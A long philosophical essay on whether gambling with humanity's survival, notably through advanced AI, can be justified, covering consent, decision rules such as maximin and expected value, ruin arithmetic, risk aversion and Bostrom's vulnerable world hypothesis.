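In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of harm still violates a person's right not to be harmed. Forbidding every chance of harm would rule out driving and mining. But a cut-off seems arbitrary, because it is unclear why a small probability of harm should be excused when stealing even a penny violates a right. Nozick considered allowing risky acts if people compensate anyone they injure, but noted that this would not compensate people for their fear. He also thought that those who ban a normal activity for their own safety may owe compensation to the person they stop, such as an epileptic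 forbidden to drive, but would owe nothing to someone they stopped from playing Russian roulette on unwilling others.

Nobody could provide compensation after human extinction, because no one would be left to pay or be paid. Payment in advance is conceivable, but giving people money for a risk they never accepted does not mean they have agreed to it.

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that others may override this right if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving is an example. A cyclist who never agreed to share the road with lorries still eats food that lorries deliver, and other people accept similar dangers for her benefit. A factory that poisons one village's water for the profit of distant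 shareholders does not meet this condition.

To be morally justified, a gamble with humanity's future would have to benefit everyone exposed to it, including people in countries that get the technology late or never. It would also have to distribute the danger fairly. A catastrophe that kills everyone is only superficially equal, because a child stands to lose seventy years of life and an old man perhaps five. The investor who shares the danger with both of them also keeps most of the gains if things go well.

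Johann Frick asked in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) whether imposing a risk is justified if it is in each person's interest beforehand. He imagined a million children who will die of a virus without treatment. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a damaged leg. The other would give each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. About a thousand children would die if doctors chose the second vaccine, but Frick argued that doctors may choose it because it offers every child the better prospect.

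This reasoning can also justify a gamble with everyone's life. Suppose a technology has a 1% chance of killing everybody and otherwise gives each person one extra year. Someone with 40 years left would expect 0.99 × 41, or about 40.6 years. The gamble slightly improves that person's prospects, and perhaps nearly everyone's, even though the expected number of deaths is 80 million. Because the test considers each person's prospects separately, a thousand scattered deaths among a million people count much the same as a one in a thousand chance that all million die together, even though only the second could end their society. Frick has argued elsewhere that humanity's survival is valuable in itself, which would give him a reason outside this test to reject the gamble.

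A public decision to take the gamble would be better than a private one, but it would not fully answer the moral objection. A parliament can authorise an airport because those who suffer the noise can vote, complain and change the law. However, a parliament does not represent foreigners, and a majority cannot ordinarily authorise a threat to the lives of the minority. Jonas doubted that representative government could protect the future. He even discussed whether a well-meaning tyranny or a useful public lie might become necessary, and critics have called him an authoritarian for it. Dinneen reads those pages as part of the heuristics of fear, intended to frighten readers into restraining themselves before someone restrains them by force. Still, a government that imposed restraint by deceiving its citizens would deny them a say, as do those who gamble with their future without asking them.

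### Russian roulette with everyone

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard textbook on AI, makes the complaint about consent against companies that try to build machines more capable than humans. He compares them to people who play Russian roulette with everyone on Earth without asking permission. In February 2026 he told the news agency AFP that governments were failing in their duty by allowing it.

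Forced Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers carries about a 17% chance of death. That is close to the mean answer in Grace's survey of AI researchers, but the median answer was 5%, equivalent to one bullet in twenty chambers. In a blind gamble, nobody knows how many chambers there are. The comparison is weakest on benefits, because the victim of forced roulette gains nothing by surviving, whereas many people might gain from advanced AI.

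Lowering the odds of disaster does not remove the moral objection. Nobody may fire a revolver at a stranger's child for money, even if only one of its thousand chambers is loaded. Drivers may expose the same child to a small risk. By Hansson's standard, the difference is that the child's family takes part in driving, benefits from it and has some say over it. The dispute over AI is partly about whether developing it is more like firing the revolver or like driving.

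In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which proposes conditions that would make the risk legitimate. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks, until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, public figures from across the political spectrum, and Stuart Russell, who said that it was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures.

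The two conditions address the two main complaints in the moral argument. Scientific consensus would reduce the gap between power and foresight, and public support would replace a private decision with a shared one. The statement does not specify how much agreement is enough, whose support counts or who would judge. In the institute's own poll of 2,000 American adults, 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until scientists had shown it to be safe, or should never be developed. The institute campaigns on the issue, so its poll deserves some caution, and Americans are about 4% of the people at risk. The statement is also more permissive than Jonas, who would not have accepted public enthusiasm as a justification for putting humanity's existence in real danger.

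### The reply of those who go ahead

Some developers accept that they are gambling. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has described its strategy as a calculated bet. It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier. This is Jonas's exception again, and it has the same weakness as in the arms race, because every developer can say the same of its rivals, and each one that acts on the argument makes powerful AI more likely to arrive whatever the others do. The argument may still be correct for a particular company at a particular moment. Even then, it is a better defense against the charge of recklessness than against the complaint about consent, since the public did not choose the careful company either.

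Others deny that AI is such a gamble, because they expect it to remain a tool that people can correct as they go, like earlier machines whose inventors asked nobody's permission. If they are right that AI could not destroy humanity, Jonas's argument does not apply. But under his rule they would have to show that catastrophe is not a serious possibility, rather than just that their forecast is as good as the pessimists'.

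Bostrom gives the most direct answer to the roulette comparison. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he likens developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 60 million people die every year, and superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. Considering only the interests of people now alive, he finds that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting. His argument treats superintelligence as a rescue rather than an improvement, and rescue is the only purpose for which Jonas allowed staking everything.

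Jonas had considered both halves of this answer. In his lecture he doubted that ageing was simply an evil to abolish, because a world without death would have no room for births, and so no one would see it for the first time. In the book he granted that a patient may reasonably choose a radical cure that might kill him, but thought humanity should prefer imperfect remedies that keep it alive. Each patient is going to die, but humanity is not terminally ill. The doubt about ageing will persuade few people who are dying. The distinction between the patient and humanity is stronger, because a surgeon operates only on someone who has agreed, while this gamble would include everyone who had refused.

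## Whether such a gamble is irrational

If everyone on Earth agreed to the gamble, the objection about consent would no longer apply, at least for people now alive, but the gamble might still be irrational. Whether it is depends on the decision rule one uses, and respectable rules give different answers even in a simple case.

Suppose a technology has a 95% chance of doubling the value of humanity's future and a 5% chance of causing extinction. If the future without the technology is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, using the technology has an expected value of 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 0 = 1.9, compared with 1 for refusing it. Someone who maximises expected value would therefore use it, and would do so at any chance of extinction below 50%.

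If a second technology arrives with the same odds, and then a third, the calculation favours accepting each time, because the possible gain grows in proportion to the future at stake. After twenty acceptances the expected value is 1.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 376,000 times the starting value, but the chance that humanity still exists is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%. After a hundred, the chance of survival is 0.6%, and an expected-value maximiser would still accept the next gamble. The high average comes entirely from the cases in which humanity wins every time, and humanity can't pool its risk with others as Knight's insurer can.

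This example has known odds, so it is not a blind gamble. When the odds are unknown, one could treat every outcome as equally likely. Success and extinction then get 50% each, and accepting is worth as much as refusing. But someone who counts extinction by war and by plague as separate outcomes gets a two-thirds chance of extinction and refuses. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls this method essentially arbitrary, which seems right.

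### Guarding against the worst case

Under the maximin rule, people should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, regardless of probabilities. The worst outcome of accepting the gamble is extinction, worth 0, and the worst outcome of refusing is the future as it stands, worth 1, so they should refuse. They should refuse even if the chance of extinction is one in a billion. The rule therefore seems sensible when the odds are unknown, but absurd when the chance of extinction is known to be tiny.

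Sunstein repeats an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people would choose B, the maximin choice, if they had no idea how likely each outcome was. If they learned that the chance of the bullet was one in ten million, some would switch to A.

To say when maximin is reasonable, Gardiner borrowed three conditions from the American philosopher John Rawls: the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gaining more than the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcome of the other options. Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic.

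Extinction is plainly an outcome people could hardly accept. A blind gamble also meets the condition about probabilities, although the example, with its stated 5%, does not. The condition that people care little for the gains is harder to apply. Someone who adds up value as in the example will count the doubling as a gain as large as the loss, but someone who thinks humanity already has enough to look forward to may care much less about it. Jonas's ban on staking everything for improvement depends on a similar attitude. So Gardiner's principle condemns a blind gamble taken for faster aircraft, but gives no clear answer when the prize is an end to most disease.

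Sunstein argues that people who can remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe for a dollar hardly need a principle to justify paying, but that in most real disputes precaution is expensive. Following maximin on climate change, for instance, would mean large and immediate cuts in emissions, probably with higher energy prices and more poverty. He defends the rule against economists who say it assumes infinite aversion to risk, because their objection presupposes probabilities that the chooser doesn't have. But he thinks such complete ignorance is rare. Regulators can often say at least that a risk lies between 1% and 5%, and a range may be enough to guide a decision. In the running example, a person who knew only that the chance of extinction was between 1% and 30% could tell that accepting had the higher expected value.

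He suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other outcomes, and how much one gives up to avoid it. A technology that might bring $2 billion a year or lose $10 million fails maximin, yet a government might reasonably allow it. His approach requires people to say roughly how much worse one outcome is than another, which is one of the things they disagree about when the outcome is extinction.

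Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, argued for precautions against the worst case whenever catastrophe is possible. He gave three grounds: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses, politicians delay when the costs come now and the benefits much later, and risk differs from uncertainty. The first two correct how people apply expected value, so they give someone who has already counted extinction in full and still arrives at 1.9 no reason to refuse the gamble in the running example. Only the third, uncertainty, could justify overriding the calculation. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, called the rule in general "a terrible idea" for regulation, though attractive under certain conditions.

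All of these rules become less useful when refusing the technology could also end humanity. Suppose the technology is the only defence against some future plague. The worst outcome is then 0 for either option, so maximin gives a tie. Breaking the tie by comparing the next-worst outcomes favours the gamble, 2 against 1. Gardiner's conditions no longer hold, because the cautious option doesn't guarantee an acceptable minimum. Sunstein's principle recommends precautions against both catastrophes, but it may be impossible to combine them. Sunstein made the same objection to precaution in general in *The Paralyzing Principle*, arguing that with risks on all sides, a fully consistent version forbids every step, "including no step at all".

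In *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, Leben draws the bolder conclusion that people should build AI. He treats human extinction as an infinite loss. AI might cause it, but humanity might also die out without AI if it met a threat that it needed advanced machines to survive. He argues that these two infinite losses cancel, so the ordinary benefits of AI decide the matter. But they cancel only because infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity. By the same reasoning, a 90% chance of extinction would be no worse than a 1% chance, which is implausible. If humanity could end either with AI or without it, one should compare how likely each outcome is, and neither maximin nor infinite losses allow that comparison.

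### Ruin and repeated risks

In 2014, Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes about rare events, and four co-authors argued that cost-benefit analysis should not be used for some harms. It suits losses from which people can recover, but ruin is permanent and wipes out all earlier gains. Someone who repeatedly accepts a small chance of ruin will almost certainly be ruined eventually.

The arithmetic is short. If each exposure carries an independent probability *p* of ruin, the chance of surviving one is 1 − *p* and the chance of surviving *n* is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Therefore

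P(ruin within *n* exposures) = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *p* is 5% and there are twenty exposures, the total risk is 64%. The same formula gives the 63% mentioned earlier for a risk of 0.1% a year over 1,000 years. However small *p* is, the total risk approaches certainty as *n* grows.

Taleb and his co-authors also warned, in a passage Sunstein quotes, that "a lack of observations of explicit harm does not show absence of hidden risks". They applied their rule only to harms that can spread through a whole system, and left local accidents, even deadly ones, to ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

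On this view, one should refuse the gamble in the running example whatever the prize. The formula shows that a policy of accepting such gambles is disastrous, but it doesn't quite establish that one should refuse a single gamble, which still leaves a 95% chance of survival. That conclusion also requires the political claim that a society which accepts the first gamble will probably accept the next. This seems plausible when the same companies and governments face the same temptations each time.

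The formula also assumes that *p* stays the same. A risk of extinction that starts at 10% and halves every century, like the falling risk of AI failure described earlier, leaves about an 81% chance of surviving for ever. But if the risk falls too slowly, eventual extinction is still certain. If it is 10% in the first century, 5% in the second, about 3.3% in the third, and so on, always 10% divided by the number of the century, humanity has a 47% chance of lasting a thousand centuries and a 24% chance of lasting a million, and the chance keeps falling towards zero. This is because the sum of these risks grows without limit, whereas the halving risks never add up to more than 20%. Humanity can therefore survive for ever only if the risk falls fast enough, though it never has to reach zero.

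Refusing the gamble can also lead to ruin. Suppose humanity faces a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year, and a technology carries a one-time 5% chance of extinction but would afterwards cut the background risk to 0.01% a year. The chance of surviving 1,000 years is 37% without the technology and 0.95 × 0.905, or 86%, with it. A rule against taking any risk of ruin forbids both options, so it can't help choose between them. Someone who wants to minimize the chance of ruin should take the gamble, but only if the figures are reliable, which they aren't in a blind gamble.

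### When every century is dangerous

If risk never falls, preventing one catastrophe mostly just gives humanity time until the next. *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad 2023) uses this to argue against people who believe both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it is overwhelmingly important.

His simplest model gives every century of human existence the same value *v* and the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. At a risk of 20% per century that is worth only four centuries, and at 0.1% nearly a thousand. Now let someone cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*. The chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. Surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, which is the value of this century plus everything expected after it. Multiplying the two gives

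gain = *f* × *r* × (*v*/*r*) = *f* × *v*

The value of reducing this century's risk by a given proportion doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Halving a 20% risk is worth half a century of human existence, and so is halving a 2% risk. Even eliminating this century's risk gains only one century, because later centuries remain just as dangerous. Halving a large risk may be harder than halving a small one, so one could instead compare equal reductions in percentage points. On that comparison, a higher risk makes a reduction less valuable. Per percentage point, a reduction is worth a hundred times more when the risk is 0.2% than when it is 20%.

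Eight billion lives are still worth saving for their own sake. Thorstad's conclusion concerns the additional, astronomical value that comes from the distant future. He finds one good way to keep that value alongside high present risk, the hypothesis of a "time of perils", in which the danger is great now but soon becomes very low. *High risk, low reward* gives these values for cutting this century's risk by a tenth, if the risk is 20% per century during the perilous period:

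| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 *v* | 0.4 *v* | 0.1 *v* |
| 0.1% | 16 *v* | 2.8 *v* | 0.1 *v* |
| 0.01% | 160 *v* | 26.9 *v* | 0.1 *v* |

*High risk, low reward* compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first person should spend heavily on safety. The second will almost certainly die whatever she does, and might do better to enjoy the time she has. The halving series above resembles the weekend case. Removing its first risk, of 10%, raises the chance of surviving for ever from 81% to 90%, even with all the later risks included.

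Thorstad doubts that the perils will be short, though some writers hope that humanity will grow wiser or more united. If all countries merged into one actor, the stake in survival of a country with 5% of the world's people would grow by a factor of no more than twenty, far less than the fall in risk that the time of perils hypothesis requires. The stakes of India and China, which each have more than 15% of the world's people, would grow even less. He does not address whether advanced AI might end the perils, which he considers too large a subject for one paper.

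The best reply is that nobody should be sure the risk will stay high. A forum post, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low probability of lasting a billion years. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the risk falls to 0.01% after two perilous centuries, and a nine in ten chance that it stays at 20% forever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 16 *v* on average, nearly all of it from the case where the risk falls. The post also cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks that a widely used figure of 0.1% a year is at least ten times too high. Someone who finds 0.1% and 0.01% equally credible will give humanity about an 18% chance of lasting 10,000 years, while someone certain of 0.1% will give it about a 1 in 22,000 chance.

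Thorstad's argument also implies that opponents of the gamble weaken their own expected-value case when they warn that humanity faces many other existential dangers. Suppose a technology has a 5% chance of ending humanity and otherwise brings a single benefit worth as much as one century, *v*. If the background risk is 20% in every century, the future is worth 4 *v* without the technology and 0.95 × 5 *v*, or 4.75 *v*, with it. If the background risk is 0.1%, the future is worth 999 *v* without the technology and 950 *v* with it. A person who maximises expected value should therefore accept this gamble when the background risk is 20% and refuse it when the risk is 0.1%. The technology that doubles the value of the future is worth accepting in both cases, because its benefit grows with that value.

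### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

If a one in ten chance of a vast future can decide the matter, perhaps a one in a trillion chance can too. The standard illustration is Pascal's mugging, which Eliezer Yudkowsky devised and Bostrom later retold. An unarmed stranger asks for £10 and promises to use magical powers to save lives in return. The victim thinks the chance that this is true is one in 10<sup>20</sup>, so the stranger promises to save 10<sup>30</sup> lives. The expected gain is then ten billion lives, and someone who strictly maximises expected value would hand over the money.

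*Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (Pettigrew, 2022) offers a less fanciful example, comparing a donation to a malaria charity with the same donation to a fund against extinction. The malaria donation has a 90% chance of giving ten children 70 more years each, so it adds 630 expected years of life. The donation to the fund might lower the risk of extinction by one in a million billion. If the future could hold nine billion billion years of human life, that adds 9,000 expected years, so the fund has the higher expected value even though the donation will almost certainly change nothing. The same arithmetic, like Kent's limit on collider risk, can rule out experiments because of far-fetched dangers.

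The most common remedy is to ignore dangers below some level of plausibility. According to the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, all scholars of precaution seem to agree that it requires a realistic possibility of harm. Leben and Gardiner both include such a condition. But Sunstein points out that dismissing an outcome as unrealistic already involves judging its probability, so the rule depends on probabilities more than it seems to.

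Because small risks accumulate, the threshold has to apply to their total, as the limit on risky projects does. It should also apply to the danger itself rather than to one person's effect on it. A single donor to an asteroid watch barely changes the odds of extinction, but if every donor stopped giving for that reason, there would be no asteroid watch.

Another remedy is to put a ceiling on value. If no future can count for more than ten times the present one, a promise with a probability of one in 10<sup>20</sup> can't count for much, however grand it is. A ceiling also stops the repeated gambler. After three successes the future is worth 8, and a fourth gamble offers a 95% chance of 10, so he accepts. If he wins, he stops because he can't gain any more. His chance of surviving all four gambles is 81%. The drawback is that near the ceiling a trillion additional happy lives count for almost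 nothing, and nobody has convincingly explained where the ceiling should be.

One can also answer the mugger by imagining a second stranger who will kill 10<sup>30</sup> people if anyone pays the first. With no evidence for either story, the two threats cancel out, as the risks did for the dropped pencil. But if there is even slightly more reason to believe one stranger than the other, the difference in probability, multiplied by 10<sup>30</sup>, again outweighs everything else.

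None of these remedies justifies dismissing the running example, because 5% is not a tiny probability. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% for human extinction from AI is not tiny in this sense either. Calling a warning "Pascalian" is a good reply only to someone who has no credible account of how the loss would happen and relies on its size instead.

### Aversion to risk

Many people dislike the running example simply because it is risky. Ordinary expected value gives no weight to risk itself, but the philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory that does. Pettigrew explains it with a birdwatcher, Sheila, who gets equal pleasure from every new species. One reserve guarantees her 49 new species. Another gives her an equal chance of seeing 100 or none, so the expected number is 50. Choosing the first reserve seems reasonable, though its expected value is lower.

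In Buchak's theory, a person starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible improvements, giving each less weight than its probability if she is averse to risk. With two outcomes the formula is

value = worse + *R*(chance of the better) × (better − worse)

where *R* is a function describing her attitude to risk. If *R*(*x*) = *x*, this is ordinary expected value. If *R*(*x*) = *x*<sup>2</sup>, an even chance of 100 species is worth 0.25 × 100, or 25, and Sheila takes the sure 49.

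With the same attitude, she would accept the gamble with humanity. *R*(0.95) is about 0.90, so accepting is worth 1.8, well above 1. With a function of the form *x*<sup>*n*</sup>, she refuses only if *n* is about 14 or more, and someone that cautious would take a single guaranteed species over an even chance of a hundred. A person who put half the weight on the worst possible outcome, however unlikely, and half on expected value would also refuse, since 0.5 × 1.9 is 0.95, but that rule is already halfway to maximin. Moderate risk aversion is therefore not enough reason to refuse the gamble.

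Risk aversion can even count against humanity's survival, if some futures are worse than extinction. Pettigrew imagines four futures: a billion happy years, a middling future, extinction within a century, and a billion years of misery as bad as the happy years are good. He guesses that the chance of the long happy future is one in a million and the chance of the long miserable one is one in a billion. A donation to safeguard the future raises the chance of lasting happiness by three in ten billion. It also raises the chance of lasting misery by one in ten billion, because some efforts to secure a long happy future will make it long without making it happy. By expected value, the donation is clearly good. For someone with *R*(*x*) = *x*<sup>*n*</sup> and *n* above 1.5, it is worse than doing nothing, and a donation to bring about a peaceful end to humanity is better than either.

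The result comes from how the outcomes rank. When *n* is 1.5, a small increase in the chance of the worst future counts about a thousand times as much as an equal increase in the chance of the best one, so three units of happiness can't make up for one of misery. On Pettigrew's figures even *n* = 1.1 is enough, because the ratio is then about four. Maximin implies the same thing more strongly, since certain extinction has a better worst case than any future that might be miserable. Anyone who rejects a technology because of its worst case therefore has to say whether extinction is the worst case.

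Pettigrew extends the argument to people who are not averse to risk. He describes a climber who is leading seven others on one rope and must decide whether to attempt a dangerous stretch, but cannot consult them. Five of the eight would go on and three would turn back. He thinks the leader should turn back, which suggests that someone who exposes others to harm should give extra weight to the cautious among them. Since many future people will be cautious, everyone would then have to choose cautiously on their behalf.

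Pettigrew doesn't claim to have proved that anyone should hasten extinction. In a later paper, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, he expects many readers to treat the result as a refutation of the moral theory behind it, which adds up pleasure and pain, but he remains agnostic himself. If art and science have value of their own, a happy future gains value that a miserable one doesn't lose, and enough of this value would reverse the conclusion.

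One could also reject Buchak's theory. Suppose Sheila chooses a reserve on each of two days, and the second day's risky reserve has 100 species in exactly the conditions in which the first day's has none. If she chooses the safe reserve both times, she sees 98 species, while two gambles would have guaranteed her 100. Pettigrew answers that if she knew about both choices in advance, the theory would have her take both gambles. This is a fair defence, but societies usually face new technologies one at a time, without knowing what will come next.

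Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, dispute the step from the climber to future people. They suggest that the climber should turn back because people have a duty not to expose others to serious harm without consent, whatever those others feel about risk. Deferring to future people's attitudes to risk also becomes unworkable when a choice affects who will exist. They imagine someone who can have a child now, with equal chances of a very happy and a very unhappy life, or a different child later who will certainly be fairly content. The first child would grow up cautious and the second bold. Whichever child the parent has, the choice was wrong by that child's attitude to risk, since the cautious attitude favors waiting and the bold one favors the gamble. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* reaches the related conclusion that there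 is no known way to combine people's attitudes to risk when the population varies and still respect those attitudes in the ordinary case.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's most practical reply is that extinction is a poor way to avoid lasting misery. Whatever one's attitude to risk, shifting probability from a miserable future to a good one is better than shifting the same amount to extinction. They add that humanity is unlikely to end itself voluntarily, and that violent attempts could make a long miserable future more likely. A cautious person who accepts Pettigrew's figures therefore has good reason to work against permanent tyranny and mass cruelty, and to be especially wary of technologies that could make either last.

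## The vulnerable world hypothesis

Maximin, expected value and the rules about ruin apply to definite choices, such as whether to deploy a particular technology. But invention creates these choices, and inventors often don't know what they are looking for until they find it. According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued invention will eventually produce something that devastates civilization, unless people greatly change how they police and govern the world. *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, an entry on the internet forum LessWrong, traces an early version to Bertrand Russell's 1945 speech in the House of Lords, but finds no precise definition before 2019.

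### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or have mixed effects. People have drawn many balls, and he thinks the total effect on human life has been overwhelmingly good. A black ball is an invention that would by default destroy the civilization that invented it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck.

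To count as a black ball, a technology has to destroy the civilization that invents it. European ships and weapons were ruinous for the peoples of the Americas and Australia, but they do not qualify because those peoples had not invented them. The closest cases of self-destruction that Bostrom mentions are small, such as the Easter Islanders, who on one account cut down their forests and then suffered an environmental collapse. He also counts ideologies and ways of organizing people as technology, so a method of running criminal gangs that no police force could contain might be a black ball.

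In the simplest version of the metaphor, nobody can tell a ball's colour before drawing it. Bostrom refines this by suggesting that the balls might have textures that give a clue to their colour, and that elastic bands might join some of them, so that drawing one pulls out others. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković proposes a map of possible technologies that would show in advance where the dangerous ones lie.

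A reader in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, an online discussion of the paper, added that some balls lighten the ones still in the urn. A century of medical advances, for example, has made any future man-made plague less dangerous. A ball therefore has no fixed colour. The physicist Nielsen (2023) makes the same point about fire in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Fire is much easier to live with where people have fire engines, fire-resistant materials and building laws. Another reader thought that all the balls are grey, and that a black ball is as absurd as a combination of words that drives everyone who reads it to suicide or murder. That is a fair complaint about the image, but the hypothesis requires only a technology that is bad enough in the conditions in which people discover it.

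### The exact claim

The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization has moved far enough out of the semi-anarchic default condition.

That condition is roughly the state of the world today, and it has three features. The first is a limited capacity for preventive policing. States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it practically impossible for an individual or small group to do something highly illegal, even something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes. Murders happen even in well-run states that try hard to prevent them. The second is a limited capacity for global governance, since no institution can reliably make countries cooperate when they think their vital security is at stake. The third is a wide range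 of human motives. Many people and states pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" for the lack of any authority above states. The semi-anarchic condition also includes states' incomplete control over their own citizens. This incomplete control has been tolerable so far because one murderer can kill only a limited number of people.

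Civilizational devastation means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in world GDP lasting over a decade. With eight billion people alive, 15% is 1.2 billion deaths. As a share of the population, that is more than twice the combined toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza. The Great Depression fell far short of the economic threshold. By Bostrom's figures, it reduced world output by 15% or less, and output mostly recovered within a few years.

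Bostrom set the threshold below existential catastrophe because he wanted to know whether staying in the semi-anarchic condition could be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to leaving it. Leaving might require far more surveillance and a much stronger world authority. People who value their country's independence might still prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust, even one that humanity would survive, so the case for drastic change doesn't have to rest on extinction.

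He also describes an existential version of the hypothesis, in which an existential catastrophe happens by default at some level of technology. A world whose worst technology would kill a fifth of humanity and leave the rest able to recover could be vulnerable under the main hypothesis but not under the existential version. The argument against gambling with humanity's whole future needs the existential version, so evidence for the main hypothesis supports that argument only in part. A permanent world tyranny is an existential catastrophe, but it might not count as devastation under the main hypothesis, because it could begin without mass death or an economic slump.

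Both versions describe what happens by default, so neither implies that civilization is doomed. Bostrom points out that a vulnerable world can survive if it leaves the semi-anarchic condition in a way that blocks the particular danger. A period of vulnerability can also end when someone invents an affordable defence, or when people lose the ability to make the weapon. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. *How vulnerable is the world?*, a shorter account by Bostrom and van der Merwe for general readers, takes the same position.

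The hypothesis would be hard to confirm or refute by observation. Nielsen notes that it concerns all possible future technologies, which are too many to explore, and that even an invention that wiped out humanity would not prove that the disaster had been nearly inevitable. He still thinks people can judge the hypothesis more or less plausible. He also proposes a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if they stay in the semi-anarchic condition. Many positions lie between the two.

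Bostrom introduces the hypothesis as the claim that the urn contains at least one black ball, and assumes that continued research would eventually draw it. Nielsen thinks that nobody will ever discover most possible technologies, because there are too many combinations to try. If he is right, the urn could contain a black ball that nobody ever draws. The exact hypothesis, that people will draw a black ball, is therefore a stronger claim than that the urn contains one.

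### Easy nukes

To show what a black ball might be like, Bostrom changes one fact of physics and asks how history would have gone. On 12 September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". He was so annoyed that he went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but in the thought experiment it needs only a battery and a metal object between two sheets of glass.

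Szilard first tries to keep the discovery secret. He knows that other physicists will have the same idea, so he asks them to stop publishing. Few will agree unless he explains why, and explaining spreads the secret. Meanwhile physics advances, until any inventive science student could work out how to make the bomb.

He then enlists Albert Einstein, as he did in reality, and together they persuade President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside guarded government laboratories. The government can't explain the ban in public. Physicists who have lost their jobs speculate about the danger, and some guess correctly and tell their friends to show how clever they are. Somebody who thinks the ban is a mistake publishes the secret on principle. Even if nothing leaks in the United States, scientists in other countries make the discovery independently.

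Once a few cities have been destroyed, governments have enough support to try confiscating the materials. Civilization can hardly do without metal. Governments can seize batteries and stop glass production, but people hide batteries, and broken window glass is everywhere. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, people abandon the cities, live without electricity, and submit to informers, constant monitoring and summary execution for possessing the wrong materials. In the pessimistic one, societies split into factions that fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can assemble a bomb. The survivors would still remember how to make one, so the danger would return as soon as their descendants could again produce glass and electricity.

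The ingredients are chosen to be as hard to control as possible. Real nuclear bombs are far easier to control because they need a rare material, but Nielsen gives some reasons not to take this for granted. The energy in a nuclear explosion is surprisingly cheap, since electricity equal to one kiloton of explosive would cost on the order of $50,000 at wholesale prices. He also cites Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, who thought a crude bomb would be fairly simple to build for anyone who already had the plutonium. The main obstacle was getting one substance, and Szilard could not have known on his walk that this obstacle would exist.

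### Four types of vulnerability

The easy nukes scenario is Bostrom's model for a **Type-1** vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly devastate civilization with it. The more damage one use does, the less easy the technology has to be. If five fairly skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead use that year to make a germ that kills billions after a single release, civilization would probably last only a few years. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

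Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would not be deterred by any punishment. In a population of eight billion, that is over 8,000 people. They don't need to know about one another, because each can destroy a city alone.

Halving the number of potential attackers would reduce the danger by much less than half. Nobody knows in advance whether the next such weapon would let one person kill a million people or everybody, so devastation might require thousands of attackers or only one. Suppose there are 10,000 potential attackers, and the number required is equally likely to fall in each of the ranges 1 to 10, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and 1,000 to 10,000. These ranges are four equal steps on a logarithmic scale, and cutting the attackers to 5,000 moves only 0.3 of a step, so it would prevent devastation in about 7.5% of cases. Bostrom reasons the same way and estimates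 5 or 10%.

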